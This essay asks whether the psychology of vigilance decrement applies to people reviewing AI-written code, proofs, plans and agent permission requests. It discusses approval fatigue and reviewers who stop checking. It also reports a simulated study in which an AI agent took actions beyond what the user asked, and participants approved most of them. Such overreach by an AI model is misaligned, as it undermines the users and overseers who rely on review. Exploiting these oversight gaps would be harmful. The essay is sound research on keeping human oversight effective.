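# Do vigilance findings apply to people reviewing complex AI output?

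## The vigilance decrement and how it is measured

People who watch for rare signals, such as on a radar or airport X-ray screen, tend to detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It is an open question whether the same thing happens to skilled people who spend hours checking code, proofs or plans that an AI system wrote. In that work, the errors are faults of reasoning and the reader sets the pace.

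Psychologists still disagree about what declines in the vigilance decrement. A watcher who reports fewer signals over time may have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, become more reluctant to report doubtful signals, or stopped paying attention for a while. Most of the classic experiments measured little besides the number of detections, and a drop in that number is consistent with all three explanations.

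### The clock test

During the Second World War, radar observers in British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They spent long flights watching a screen for the small blip that a U-boat would produce. Although they were extensively trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, they missed more blips the longer they were on watch, according to the National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In 1943, the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025).

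Mackworth built a laboratory substitute for the radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step every second, and participants had to report each time it skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, so about one step in a hundred was a signal. Some participants kept watch for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

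*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Shalev calls the first drop drastic, which seems a strong word for a loss of that size. Participants who took a break recovered fully. In another version of the test, participants also waited for a telephone message. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. The loss was therefore temporary, and even a phone call could reverse a good part of it.

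### The usual curve, and a complaint about it

Hundreds of later experiments repeated the finding with flashes, tones, pointers and discs. According to the textbook summary in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, performance levels off 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of the decline happens within the first 15 minutes. Performance usually levels off well above zero. The review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reprints three early curves from different laboratories. In one, detection falls from about 85% of signals to about 75%, and in the other two it falls from near 70% to a little above 50%. Response times tend to lengthen over the same period. The decline comes earlier under harder conditions, sometimes within a few minutes of the start.

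If a person checking AI output followed this curve during a long session, most of the decline in their performance would come in the first half-hour, and the third hour would be little worse than the second. A reviewer who holds steady for an hour and then gets worse is showing a different pattern, perhaps fatigue.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, a technical report for the US Office of Naval Research, complained that the decrement was "more presumed than established" and that theory had gone far beyond the data. He had gathered 37 studies from 1950 to 1971, all of which used a simple visual signal in a known place. When he plotted all their results against time on watch, the correlation was near zero.

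Much of the trouble was that few experimenters had measured how well participants could detect the signal before the watch began, so nobody could tell how much their performance declined during it. Many had also averaged their results over blocks of 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which hides the period when performance changes fastest. Teichner used the best score in the first 30 minutes of each study as a substitute baseline. Grouping the studies by this baseline produced a family of similar curves. Detection fell by about 10 percentage points on average, with half of the loss occurring within 15 minutes, almost all of it by 35 minutes, and all of it within an hour.

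That repair builds some decline into the result, because the best of several noisy scores will usually be followed by a worse one even if nothing has changed. Losses also varied widely around the average, with about as many studies showing a loss of less than 10 points as more. The largest losses came in tasks where people had to follow a moving clock hand or pointer with their eyes, and Teichner attributed the extra loss to tired eyes. He left the worst case, a continuously sweeping clock hand, out of the main curves. Ten points is therefore a reasonable central figure for simple visual signals, but the loss on any particular task may be quite different.

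### Signal detection theory

From the early 1960s psychologists could describe the decline better, using signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each item gives the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. The evidence is noisy, so signals and non-signals each produce a bell-shaped spread of values, and the two spreads overlap. The observer sets a cutoff and says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Saying "yes" to a signal is a hit, saying "no" to one is a miss, and saying "yes" to a non-signal is a false alarm.

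Two numbers describe such an observer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two spreads, in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the centres; the higher it is, the more evidence the observer demands before saying "yes". If the spreads are normal and equally wide, then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

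false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

A hypothetical observer starts a watch with d′ = 2.0 and c = 0.2, which gives a hit rate of Φ(0.8), or 79%, and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−1.2), or 11.5%. Later, the hit rate falls to about 66%. At least three changes could have produced that drop.

The observer may have become stricter. If c rises to 0.6 and d′ stays at 2.0, hits fall to 66% and false alarms fall by half, to 5.5%. This observer still distinguishes signals from non-signals as well as before but no longer reports the doubtful ones, presumably because signals have turned out to be rare.

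Or the observer's sensitivity may have dropped, to 1.6, with the cutoff still in the same place relative to the non-signals. Hits again come to 66%, while false alarms stay at 11.5%. (The value of c goes up to 0.4 in this case, but only because the midpoint has moved. A published rise in c does not always mean a stricter observer.)

The last possibility is that the observer has started to lapse, so on some items the response no longer depends on what is on the screen. If this happens on 17% of items and the observer always answers "no" on those, the hit and false alarm rates both fall by 17%, to about 65% and 9.6%.

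| What changed | Hits | False alarms | d′ computed from these rates | c computed from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 78.8% | 11.5% | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Stricter criterion | 65.5% | 5.5% | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Lower sensitivity | 65.5% | 11.5% | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Lapses on 17% of items | 65.4% | 9.6% | 1.7 | 0.46 |

Guessing is a fourth component. An observer whose mind has wandered may still press "yes" some of the time, and the hit rate falls if such guesses become less frequent. If the observer lapses on 17% of items throughout, a shift from guessing "yes" on half of those items to never guessing "yes" would by itself lower the hit rate by 8.5 percentage points.

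In a review of AI-written code, these would be different problems. A reviewer with a stricter criterion notices the suspicious line but lets it go, so a lower threshold for raising comments might catch the fault. A reviewer who lapses looks at the line without judging it, and changing the threshold won't help. If a study reports only the share of faults found in each hour, readers can't tell which problem occurred.

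### Why hits and false alarms are not enough

Although the false-alarm column of the table differs from row to row, counting false alarms as well as hits often fails to solve the problem in practice, for two reasons.

One difficulty is that people on watch make very few false alarms. Suppose the observer above had begun with the same 79% of hits but with false alarms on only one non-signal in a thousand. A stricter criterion would cut that rate to about one in four thousand, while a loss of sensitivity would not change it. In a block of a thousand non-signals, the expected number of false alarms would be a quarter in the first case and one in the second, a difference no experiment could detect. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe this as a floor effect and argue for tasks that provoke more false alarms. Teichner had earlier judged signal detection theory unsuitable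 for vigilance data and left its measures out of his analysis, because false alarms were so scarce and participants knew little about how often signals would come.

The other reason is that yes-or-no data provide only two numbers, the hit rate and the false alarm rate, but there are four unknowns: criterion, sensitivity, lapse rate and guess rate. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that such data cannot determine all four. In the last row of the table, only the lapse rate changes, but the standard formulas give both a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

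Published data have the same ambiguity. In *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, d′ fell from 3.88 in the first ten minutes of a 40-minute task to 3.22 in the last ten, and c rose from 0.22 to 0.43. These averages don't show whether participants became both less sensitive and stricter, which is the natural reading, or lapsed more often. By the formulas above, the averages correspond to hits falling from about 96% to 88% and false alarms rising from 1.5% to 2.1%. An observer whose sensitivity and cutoff never changed would produce the same rates by lapsing on about 9% of items late in the task and guessing "yes" on one in thirteen of those.

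This may be part of why an early disagreement lasted so long. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor, working with pauses in a sweeping clock hand, found that d′ itself declined. *The vigilance decrement* traces the dispute over the following decades. A common compromise held that the criterion shifts in most tasks and that sensitivity also falls when items come fast and each one is demanding. Jerison and Pickett had already suggested in 1963 that observers sometimes stop attending to the display, but the standard measures did not account for this.

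### Psychometric curves

The way out is to vary the strength of the signal. Instead of one kind of signal and one kind of non-signal, the experimenter shows items that range from clearly nothing to unmistakable, and plots the share of "yes" answers against strength. The result, a psychometric curve, is normally S-shaped. One simple way to write it is

P(yes) = (1 − λ) · Φ((x − k)/σ) + λ · g

where x is the strength of the item, k the cutoff, σ the noise in the observer's judgement, λ the lapse rate and g the chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse. Each component leaves its own mark. A stricter cutoff slides the curve to the right. A loss of sensitivity, which is a larger σ, makes it less steep. Lapses pull down its ceiling, because a person who is not attending will miss even a glaring signal, and "yes" guesses lift its floor.

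Adding a second signal, twice as strong as the first, distinguishes the invented observer's three conditions, which looked identical on the original signal. The observer catches 99.7% of the stronger signals at the start of the watch. This falls to 99.2% with the stricter criterion, 97.7% with the lower sensitivity, and 83% with the lapses. The lapses stand out because they account for almost all misses of the stronger signal.

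McCarley and Yamani introduced this analysis to vigilance research. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), they compared the curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task and found all three changes: a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley replicated the study online in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (2021). They found decisive evidence for more lapses and strong evidence for a stricter criterion, but only anecdotal evidence for lower sensitivity.

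A larger study, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, then tested 356 people under conditions meant to reveal a loss of sensitivity. They judged the gap between two small probes in flickering visual noise, at a forced pace of 40 items a minute. Their criterion became stricter, they lapsed more often and they guessed "yes" less often, but the model comparison gave decisive evidence against any change in sensitivity. The same preprint reanalysed data from an earlier study that had reported a loss of sensitivity and traced that result to a badly specified model.

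Recent studies that use the older measure still find losses of sensitivity. In one experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d′ among participants who received no feedback fell over 18 minutes by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. But a d′ calculated only from hits and false alarms also falls when lapses become more frequent, so this result is weak evidence against the curve-based results. For simple visual tasks, the better evidence now suggests that the decrement comes mainly from a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses, with little or no loss of sensitivity.

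The method needs a signal whose strength an experimenter can set in steps. The gap between two probes has a natural scale, and Gyles and colleagues found a workable scale for columns of numbers. Mistaken assumptions in a proof have no obvious scale, and one expert may read every line with full attention and still miss a fault that another finds glaring.

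## How reviewing AI output differs from keeping watch

Like Mackworth's participants, a person reviewing AI-written code looks for something uncommon and can miss it. Whether vigilance research applies to the reviewer depends on what we mean by "applies".

The weakest claim is that reviewers find a smaller share of the faults late in a session than early in it. A stronger claim is that this decline has the same size and timing as on a watch, so it would be about ten percentage points, mostly within half an hour. The strongest claim is that the decline has the same cause, in which case whatever helps a watcher should help a reviewer too.

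### Some decline, the same curve, the same cause

Even in watchkeeping tasks, detection can decline without following the usual curve. In *Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance*, Levine, Romashko and Fleishman (1971) sorted 53 vigilance studies by the main ability each task required. When people had to compare patterns quickly, detection fell from about 80% to 65% over the first hour and stayed there. When they had to pick a known pattern out of a cluttered background, it fell by the same amount and then returned almost to its starting level. The recovery may be an artefact, since the researchers drew the curves by eye and fewer experiments ran that long. In each of these two groups, more than 80% of the studies showed some decline, but the decline was statistically significant in only half.

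Reviewers' detection rate can also fall as it does on a watch even if the reviewers themselves have not changed. Suppose they open the easy files first and reach the hard ones after twenty minutes. Their detection rate might fall by ten points within half an hour, but a rest or a phone call would not restore it, because the harder files caused the drop.

In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth distinguishes between exhaustion from checking too much AI output and inattention from having too little to do. He argues that they need almost opposite responses. An exhausted reviewer needs fewer systems to supervise, while an inattentive one needs more involvement in the work. Both might miss more faults as the day goes on, so a manager who saw only the falling detection rate could easily choose the wrong remedy.

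### A clock, a code change, a proof and a plan

The table compares the clock test with three review jobs: a 300-line code change submitted by an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction), a ten-page mathematical proof, and a plan for moving a company's records to a new database. The event rates for review are illustrative, based on the assumption that a reviewer reads the code in an hour and a 150-step proof in two and a half hours.

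| | Clock watch | Code change | Ten-page proof | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person know the signal in advance? | Yes, a skipped step | Only in general terms | Only in general terms, such as a step that does not follow | Barely; many different plans could be acceptable |
| How long does it stay visible? | About a second | As long as the reviewer likes | As long as the reader likes | As long as the reader likes, but some faults appear only in use |
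| Who sets the pace? | The apparatus | The reviewer, often with a queue waiting | The reader | The reader, up to a deadline |
| Event rate | 60 steps a minute | 5 lines a minute | 1 step a minute | A few decisions an hour |
| Prevalence | Fewer than 1 step in 100 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Memory load | The length of a normal step | The purpose of the change and the code around it | Definitions and earlier results, which are also on the page | Goals, constraints and the effects of one step on another |
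| Feedback | None in the basic test | Automated tests at once, bug reports much later | Only if someone else finds the gap | When somebody carries out the plan |
| Expertise | A few minutes' practice | Years | Years | Years |

The rows for event rate and prevalence depend on what counts as an item. If the code change contains one fault, prevalence is one in 300 when each line is an item and 100% when the whole change is one item. The clock's mechanism determines what counts as an item, but nothing does so in review, so a researcher who says that faults are rare or that items come slowly has to specify what an item is.

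The most important difference is probably that AI output stays in view. A code reviewer whose mind wanders can reread the line, while a clock watcher can miss a signal for good after two seconds of inattention. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals when the signals last longer, up to about four seconds. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Broadbent concluded in a 1971 book that detection does not decline over time at all when signals stay in view.

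To do that, though, the reviewer has to notice that something went wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that their oversight often slackened without their noticing. Even when the output stays visible, that may not help the reviewer find conceptual faults. Experimenters tell participants what a signal looks like, so participants mostly just have to look at it. But a reviewer can study a function that mishandles two simultaneous requests for ten minutes without seeing the fault.

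Expertise could help reviewers stay reliable at finding faults they detect automatically. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials, until it became automatic. Their performance then held steady throughout the watch, while tasks that still needed deliberate thought showed the usual decrement. An experienced programmer may well spot a missing bracket automatically. But the faults that matter here are design faults, and finding them takes deliberate thought however experienced the programmer is.

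### What AI authorship adds

The comparison so far would also hold for code written by a colleague. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used programmers' public writing to study what changes when an AI system writes the code. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, drew a random sample of 3,100 from the relevant recent ones, and had a language model label the claims in them. They then used these labels to build, largely by hand, a map of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

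One difference is that a reviewer who doesn't understand a colleague's code can ask why it is written that way, but no person ever had a reason for the way an agent's code is written. The reviewer has to reconstruct one. Practitioners report that this slows them down and makes the work dispiriting. It also makes them less effective, even when they try hard, because they don't have the intention they would judge the code against.

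AI-written code also tends to look clean and conventional, which practitioners believe leads reviewers to read it less closely. Reviewers with too many changes to get through start skimming. Some guard against this by treating every line as suspect, which takes longer but, by their account, catches more mistakes.

A reviewer who lacks a standard of correctness has low sensitivity, in signal detection terms, from the start. The polish and volume of AI output can also make a review poor throughout. These problems don't necessarily get worse with time on task. One programmer in the sample felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-written code than after twice as long writing code, but that is a report of tiredness and doesn't show whether the programmer missed more faults.

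Agarwal and colleagues propose their map as a theory for others to test. Public posts over-represent vocal early adopters and people with products to sell, and a language model may have written some of the posts. The posts are good evidence of what practitioners believe, but they don't reliably show how many faults reviewers miss.

Plans also often lack a standard to check them against. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that open-ended AI output often has no single correct answer. A reader who finds nothing wrong with a plan may have missed a fault, or the plan may only contain a choice that another expert would have made differently.

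### The transfer argument

Someone who expects the vigilance decrement to appear in review is relying, usually without saying so, on an argument like this:

1. Something about keeping watch causes the decrement.
2. The same thing is present when a skilled person reviews AI output.
3. Nothing in review cancels its effect.
4. So the detection of faults falls during a review session, along a similar curve.

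*The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation covers all the findings, and that several causes probably operate together in proportions that vary by task. If so, the first premise is less safe than it sounds, because the argument has to be made separately for each cause. For example, code review may share the cause that makes people stricter about reporting doubtful signals but not the cause that makes their attention lapse, or the reverse.

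Theorists also disagree about which ability declines. According to most theories that attribute the decrement to depleted mental resources, people become worse at telling signals from non-signals. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* defends a different view, that people lose the ability to keep their attention on the task while their perception of the signal is unaffected. A researcher studying review would look at the difficulty of each judgement under the first account, and at the effort of staying on the task under the second.

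The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because several things weaken the decrement and a reviewer has access to most of them. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment in which people watched a clock and responded to flashes of light. Interrupting them for 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of their responses. Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing could reduce or even remove the decrement. Predictable timing also seems to help, perhaps because it lets people rest between items. When Scerbo and his colleagues made the items arrive at irregular intervals, performance got worse.

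Code reviewers can pause whenever they like, and automated tests give them some feedback. But a reviewer with forty changes waiting may not pause, and the tests give no feedback about faults they don't cover. The premise is false for reviewers who pause when they need to and may be true for those who don't, so two teams doing nominally the same job could get different results.

Even if all three premises are true, they support only the claim that some decline occurs during review. For the decline to follow a similar curve, its cause would have to act as strongly and as quickly in review as it does when keeping watch, and the argument does not establish that.

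Evidence about longer periods cannot fill this gap. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation research to argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities needed for oversight, but they are concerned with skill lost through extended use. A reviewer could lose skill over a year and still review as well at the end of each session as at the start.

### The Parasuraman and Davies taxonomy

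The second premise would be easier to judge if psychologists knew which features of a task cause a decline. To look for these features, Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies sorted published vigilance tasks into classes in the 1970s and checked which classes showed a loss of sensitivity. They found that two distinctions between tasks mattered.

Vigilance tasks differ in the kind of judgement they require and in their event rate, which is how often items arrive. In a successive task, people compare what they see with a standard held in memory, as when they decide whether a flash is brighter than usual. In a simultaneous task, everything they need is in front of them, as when they decide whether one of two lights is dimmer than the other. An event rate counts as high when at least 24 items arrive a minute.

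Sensitivity declined only in tasks that were both successive and fast, and only in some of those. Davies and Parasuraman proposed that it declined because holding a standard in memory uses up mental resources and a rapid stream of items adds to the load.

Parasuraman tested the pattern in 1979 with sounds. In the simultaneous version, people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise. In the successive version, they listened for a tone slightly louder than the others. Each version ran at 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, which suggests that people adopted a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only in the successive version at 30 sounds a minute.

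The clock test is successive, because the blank face has no marks to measure a step against, and it is fast, at 60 steps a minute. Sensitivity can decline in fast, successive tasks, but it doesn't always. Jane Mackworth compared two kinds of clock and found that sensitivity declined with a smoothly sweeping hand but not with a jumping one.

Code review is mostly a successive task. Reviewers can find a few faults by comparing two lines on the screen, such as a value that the code stores in metres and reads as feet. To find most faults, they have to compare the code with an idea of what it should do, and when nobody can explain the intent, they have to reconstruct that idea themselves. At five lines a minute, however, the event rate is well below 24 per minute.

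Checking a proof is closer to a simultaneous task, since the definitions and earlier steps are on the page, although in practice readers hold much of the argument in memory. Judging a plan is a successive task, because the reviewer compares it with goals and constraints that it may not mention. Both tasks have a low event rate, however events are counted.

The taxonomy therefore predicts little or no loss of sensitivity for all three jobs. Performance may still change, because the criterion became stricter in every class.

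This prediction is tentative, partly because it depends on careful reading. Someone who skims at 1,500 lines an hour reads a line every 2.4 seconds, which puts the job in the fast class, and practitioners say heavy review loads lead to this kind of skimming. A 1995 meta-analysis, which added a distinction between sensory and cognitive tasks, also found losses of sensitivity in tasks well outside the successive, fast class.

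The event rate may matter only as a proxy for how hard people are working. People can judge a tone in a moment, so a slow stream of tones leaves them idle most of the time. But judging a step in a proof may take a full minute of concentrated thought, so a reviewer who gets one step a minute has no idle time. If mental load is what lowers sensitivity, a low event rate in review is only weak evidence that reviewers will stay sensitive to errors.

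Performance on slow tasks may also decline in speed rather than accuracy. In the thesis *Missed signals and the vigilance decrement*, people made successive judgements about words. At 30 words a minute, their detection fell substantially over time, while their response times stayed constant. At 15 words a minute, their responses slowed over time. People may maintain their accuracy by taking more time when they can, and a reviewer always can. A study of review that measured only the share of faults found could miss this slowdown.

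### A hard case: permission requests

Some oversight of AI looks much more like keeping watch. Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. The person answering sees short requests one after another, in an order that a machine determines. Most are harmless, and each needs a yes or a no. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in current products show a single line with the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that users can face hundreds of requests in a session.

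Even so, the event rate is low by Parasuraman and Davies's standard. Three hundred requests in three hours is one every 36 seconds, while the fast class would require more than 4,300 in that time. The requests also usually remain until someone answers them, whereas a clock signal disappears. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five programs that run agents and pass on their requests, and four wait indefinitely for an answer.

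Deciding whether to let an agent act is a successive judgement, meaning that the user has to compare what is on screen with information held in memory. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they make this decision. The practitioners said it depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. A one-line command shows little of this, so the user has to remember the rest.

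In a successive task with a low event rate, people's criterion should become stricter without a loss of sensitivity. Here the signal is a harmful request and people report it by refusing permission, so a stricter criterion means they approve more readily as the session goes on. This fits complaints about "approval fatigue", and Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as settled preferences. People could also approve more readily because they have learned, correctly, that nearly all requests are harmless.

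*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated AI agent over a simulated day. The agent took actions beyond what the user had asked for, and the requests described each action without recommending approval. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results, participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. This overall result does not show whether participants were lenient from the first request or became lenient later.

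When people review AI output, the evidence of a problem is sometimes missing from what they see, which has no counterpart in the clock test. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Being alert doesn't help a user who reads only that request.

Users can also choose to stop reviewing. In 80 of the 290 reports that the same paper analyses, people had let the agent act without asking. That decision immediately reduced their chance of catching a harmful command to zero. A vigilance curve fitted to their data would misrepresent this sudden drop as a gradual decline.

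Some products avoid the stream of requests by asking the user to approve a whole plan at the start. The task becomes a review again, with one long judgement that the user can make at their own pace instead of hundreds of short ones. The user then has to predict from the plan what the agent will do, and trust it to keep to the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers already trust agents in this way, treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions.

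## What each explanation of the decrement predicts for engaging work

Psychologists have four main explanations of the vigilance decrement: underload, resource depletion, resource control and opportunity cost. These predict different outcomes for a mathematician who spends two hours absorbed in checking an AI-written proof. If boredom causes the decrement, the mathematician should be fairly safe from it, but if mental effort causes it, absorbing work may be no safer than dull work. Opportunity cost is a general theory of mental effort, but psychologists have tested the other three mostly on simple tasks like the clock test, so applying them to review takes some extrapolation.

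### Underload and mindlessness

According to the underload account, keeping watch is too dull to hold people's attention. Because nearly every item is harmless, the watcher slips into a routine, stops thinking about each item and gives the usual response even when a signal appears. In 1997 Robertson and colleagues called this mindlessness. To encourage it, they reversed the standard task by having participants press a key for every ordinary item and hold back only for a signal. People who scored high on a questionnaire about everyday absent-mindedness did worse at this task. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people performed better when the task became more varied or engaging.

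Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, reasoned that if the reversed task made people mindless, they should find it less demanding than the standard one. The researchers asked 64 students to act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Three dots flashed up 20 times a minute, and in one flash out of 20 an outer dot was too far from the centre, which meant the part was faulty. Half of the students did the standard task, pressing a key for faulty parts, and the other half did the reversed task, pressing it only for good parts.

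Detection fell in both groups. On the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, their ratings of mental workload were almost identical and near the upper end of the scale. People who had sorted cards for four minutes gave much lower ratings, so the questionnaire could register an easy task. Both groups of inspectors also reported more distress than the card sorters and worried more about their performance after the watch than before it.

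These ratings are good evidence that watchers make an effort, but they don't rule out boredom. Forcing oneself to pay attention to something dull can be hard work, and both groups scored low on engagement afterwards. The workload comparison is also imprecise because only 16 people in each group rated their workload.

Detection fell less in the reversed version, which seems to be further evidence against the mindlessness account. But the scoring counted any failure to press as reporting a fault, so a student who briefly stopped responding could get credit for a detection. The reversed group's false alarm rate was 15.8%, compared with 3.0% in the standard group, so missed presses were common.

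The underload account predicts little or no decline in performance over two hours of absorbing review, because each step poses a new problem. It predicts a decline when the material becomes repetitive, for example when an AI agent has made the same small edit in eighty files.

### Resource depletion

Depletion theorists argue that keeping watch is tiring because each judgement uses some of a limited supply of attention, which has no chance to recover while items keep coming. Later items get less attention, so the watcher responds more slowly or misses signals. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed evidence supporting this view from performance, brain measurements and questionnaires. They concluded that people become less engaged and more distressed during a watch, and that these changes are larger when the task is harder.

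Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which more demanding tasks produced steeper declines and lack of sleep made the decline worse. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) point to evidence that blood flow in the brain falls along with detection. We would expect this if a resource were running out, but blood flow might also fall if people chose to make less effort.

Critics have long complained that resource theory is circular. If the only sign that a resource has run low is a drop in performance, depletion just redescribes the decrement. To avoid this, theorists have to specify the resource and use it to predict something new. Many have proposed that tasks with a memory load use up an additional resource, so performance on them should decline more steeply.

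*Examining the Role of Task Requirements* tested this prediction on 57 students, who watched 1,200 pairs of letters over 40 minutes. One group responded whenever the two letters differed in shape or colour, which they could judge by comparing them. The other group responded only to a red "p" with a blue "d", a combination they had to remember. The researchers adjusted how long the letters stayed on screen for each student so that everyone began at a similar level.

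Accuracy fell by about the same amount in both groups. The memory group took longer to answer, so the researchers suspected a flaw in earlier studies, many of which had counted slow answers as misses. When they applied a 1.5-second cutoff to their own data, the memory group's accuracy was lower overall than the other group's but did not fall any faster, although their abstract suggests that it did.

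This result makes it less likely that memory tasks drain a separate resource, but it does not rule out a single general resource that both tasks drain equally. Each group had fewer than 30 people, a small sample for detecting a difference between two rates of decline. The letters were also so far apart that everyone had to remember one while looking at the other, so even the "no memory" group had some memory load.

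Depletion theory predicts that accuracy or speed will decline over two hours of absorbing review, and will decline more for harder material. Nothing in the theory implies that interest slows depletion. An absorbed reviewer might even deplete the resource sooner by working harder and forgetting to pause. But the theory doesn't specify how fast people recover when they set their own pace, so it can't predict the size of the decline.

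### Resource control

*A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2015) combines parts of both these explanations. On this account, total mental capacity stays constant during a task. The mind wanders by default, so keeping it on the task requires executive control, the ability to direct one's own attention towards a goal. As this control weakens, more capacity goes to unrelated thoughts, until too little remains for the task.

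Researchers explain the weakening of control in different ways. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* treats control as something that runs down with use, while Hemmerich and colleagues say people relax it because signals are so rare that a less effortful strategy seems good enough. If control runs down, a long review session will weaken it however many faults the reviewer finds. But if people relax control because they rarely find anything, a reviewer who finds a fault every ten minutes may stay attentive, while one who has found nothing for an hour may not, even though the work is just as hard.

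Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, measured mind wandering directly. In a ten-minute online task, 310 students pressed a key for every digit except 3. The task paused 15 times for them to report where their attention had been. Between the first and last thirds of the task, their accuracy fell by about 7% and their ratings of mind wandering rose by 26%. Students whose mind wandering rose more also tended to lose more accuracy (r = −0.48). Resource control predicts this correlation, but the correlation doesn't show which change came first. People who notice that they are doing badly may give up and think about something else.

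Eye movements in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* show that the students became slower at every stage of the task, but slowed most between looking at the second letter and pressing the key. A bored person should have been slow to look at the letters. The researchers attribute the pattern to interruptions in thinking that each last tens of milliseconds, become more frequent over the watch and add up within a single judgement.

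There is less evidence that executive control itself declines. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) reported that vigilance and executive control decline together, but Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation as relatively small. They also cite a study in which executive control did not decline.

Resource control predicts that attention will drift over two hours of absorbing review, though presumably more slowly than during dull work. Difficult material leaves little spare capacity, so even a small drift could matter. Reviewers who notice that they have taken in nothing for half a page can reread it, so they lose time but may still find the fault.

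### Opportunity cost

*An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) attributes the feeling of effort to the other things a person could be thinking about, rather than to a physical resource running out. In this model, the mind keeps a running, mostly unconscious estimate of what those alternatives would be worth. When they start to look better than the task, the task feels effortful and the person withdraws from it. *Feeling the force*, in its account of the model, notes that daydreaming is always available and immediately rewarding. If the reward for the task is fixed, the task compares less well with the alternatives the longer it goes on.

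Incentives provide some of the best evidence for the opportunity-cost explanation. Mackworth's participants recovered after a telephone message urging them to try harder, which should not happen if their mental resources were exhausted. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards during a watch also improve performance, but only briefly. Depletion could still explain these results if people hold some resources in reserve. One proposal is that the brain stores a form of sugar called glycogen and uses it when extra effort seems worthwhile. A reserve would explain why the improvement is so brief, which opportunity cost does not obviously explain.

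The model is also hard to test, because nobody can observe the values that people unconsciously assign to their alternatives. A researcher who chooses those values after seeing the results can explain almost any curve. The depletion account has a similar problem, because the resource it relies on is also unmeasured.

If the model is right, reviewers will keep up their performance for two hours as long as the work stays more attractive than whatever else they could be doing. It may not stay attractive for long. Much of the interest in reading unfamiliar code comes from working out how it operates, and a good programmer may do that in the first twenty minutes. Checking the remaining cases can be tedious even when it is difficult. According to *Feeling the force*, harder tasks also have higher opportunity costs, because they leave less room for daydreaming.

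A reviewer can reduce effort by finishing each review early, which a clock watcher cannot do. With forty changes in the queue, approving the current one and moving on is an attractive alternative to examining it further. The reviewer might stay alert and busy all afternoon while giving each successive change less scrutiny.

### Breaks and changes of task

The accounts make more distinct predictions about what would restore a reviewer's performance.

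| Explanation | A ten-minute rest | A switch to another demanding task |
|---|---|---|
| Underload | Helps by breaking the monotony | Should help at least as much as a rest, if the new task is more stimulating |
| Resource depletion | Helps most, because nothing is using the resource | Helps to the extent that the new task uses different resources |
| Resource control | Helps if it restores control or renews the person's commitment to the goal | May renew attention, but the new task also requires control |
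| Opportunity cost | Helps if the person returns with less desire to do something else | Restores effort if the new task is more rewarding, but may make returning harder |

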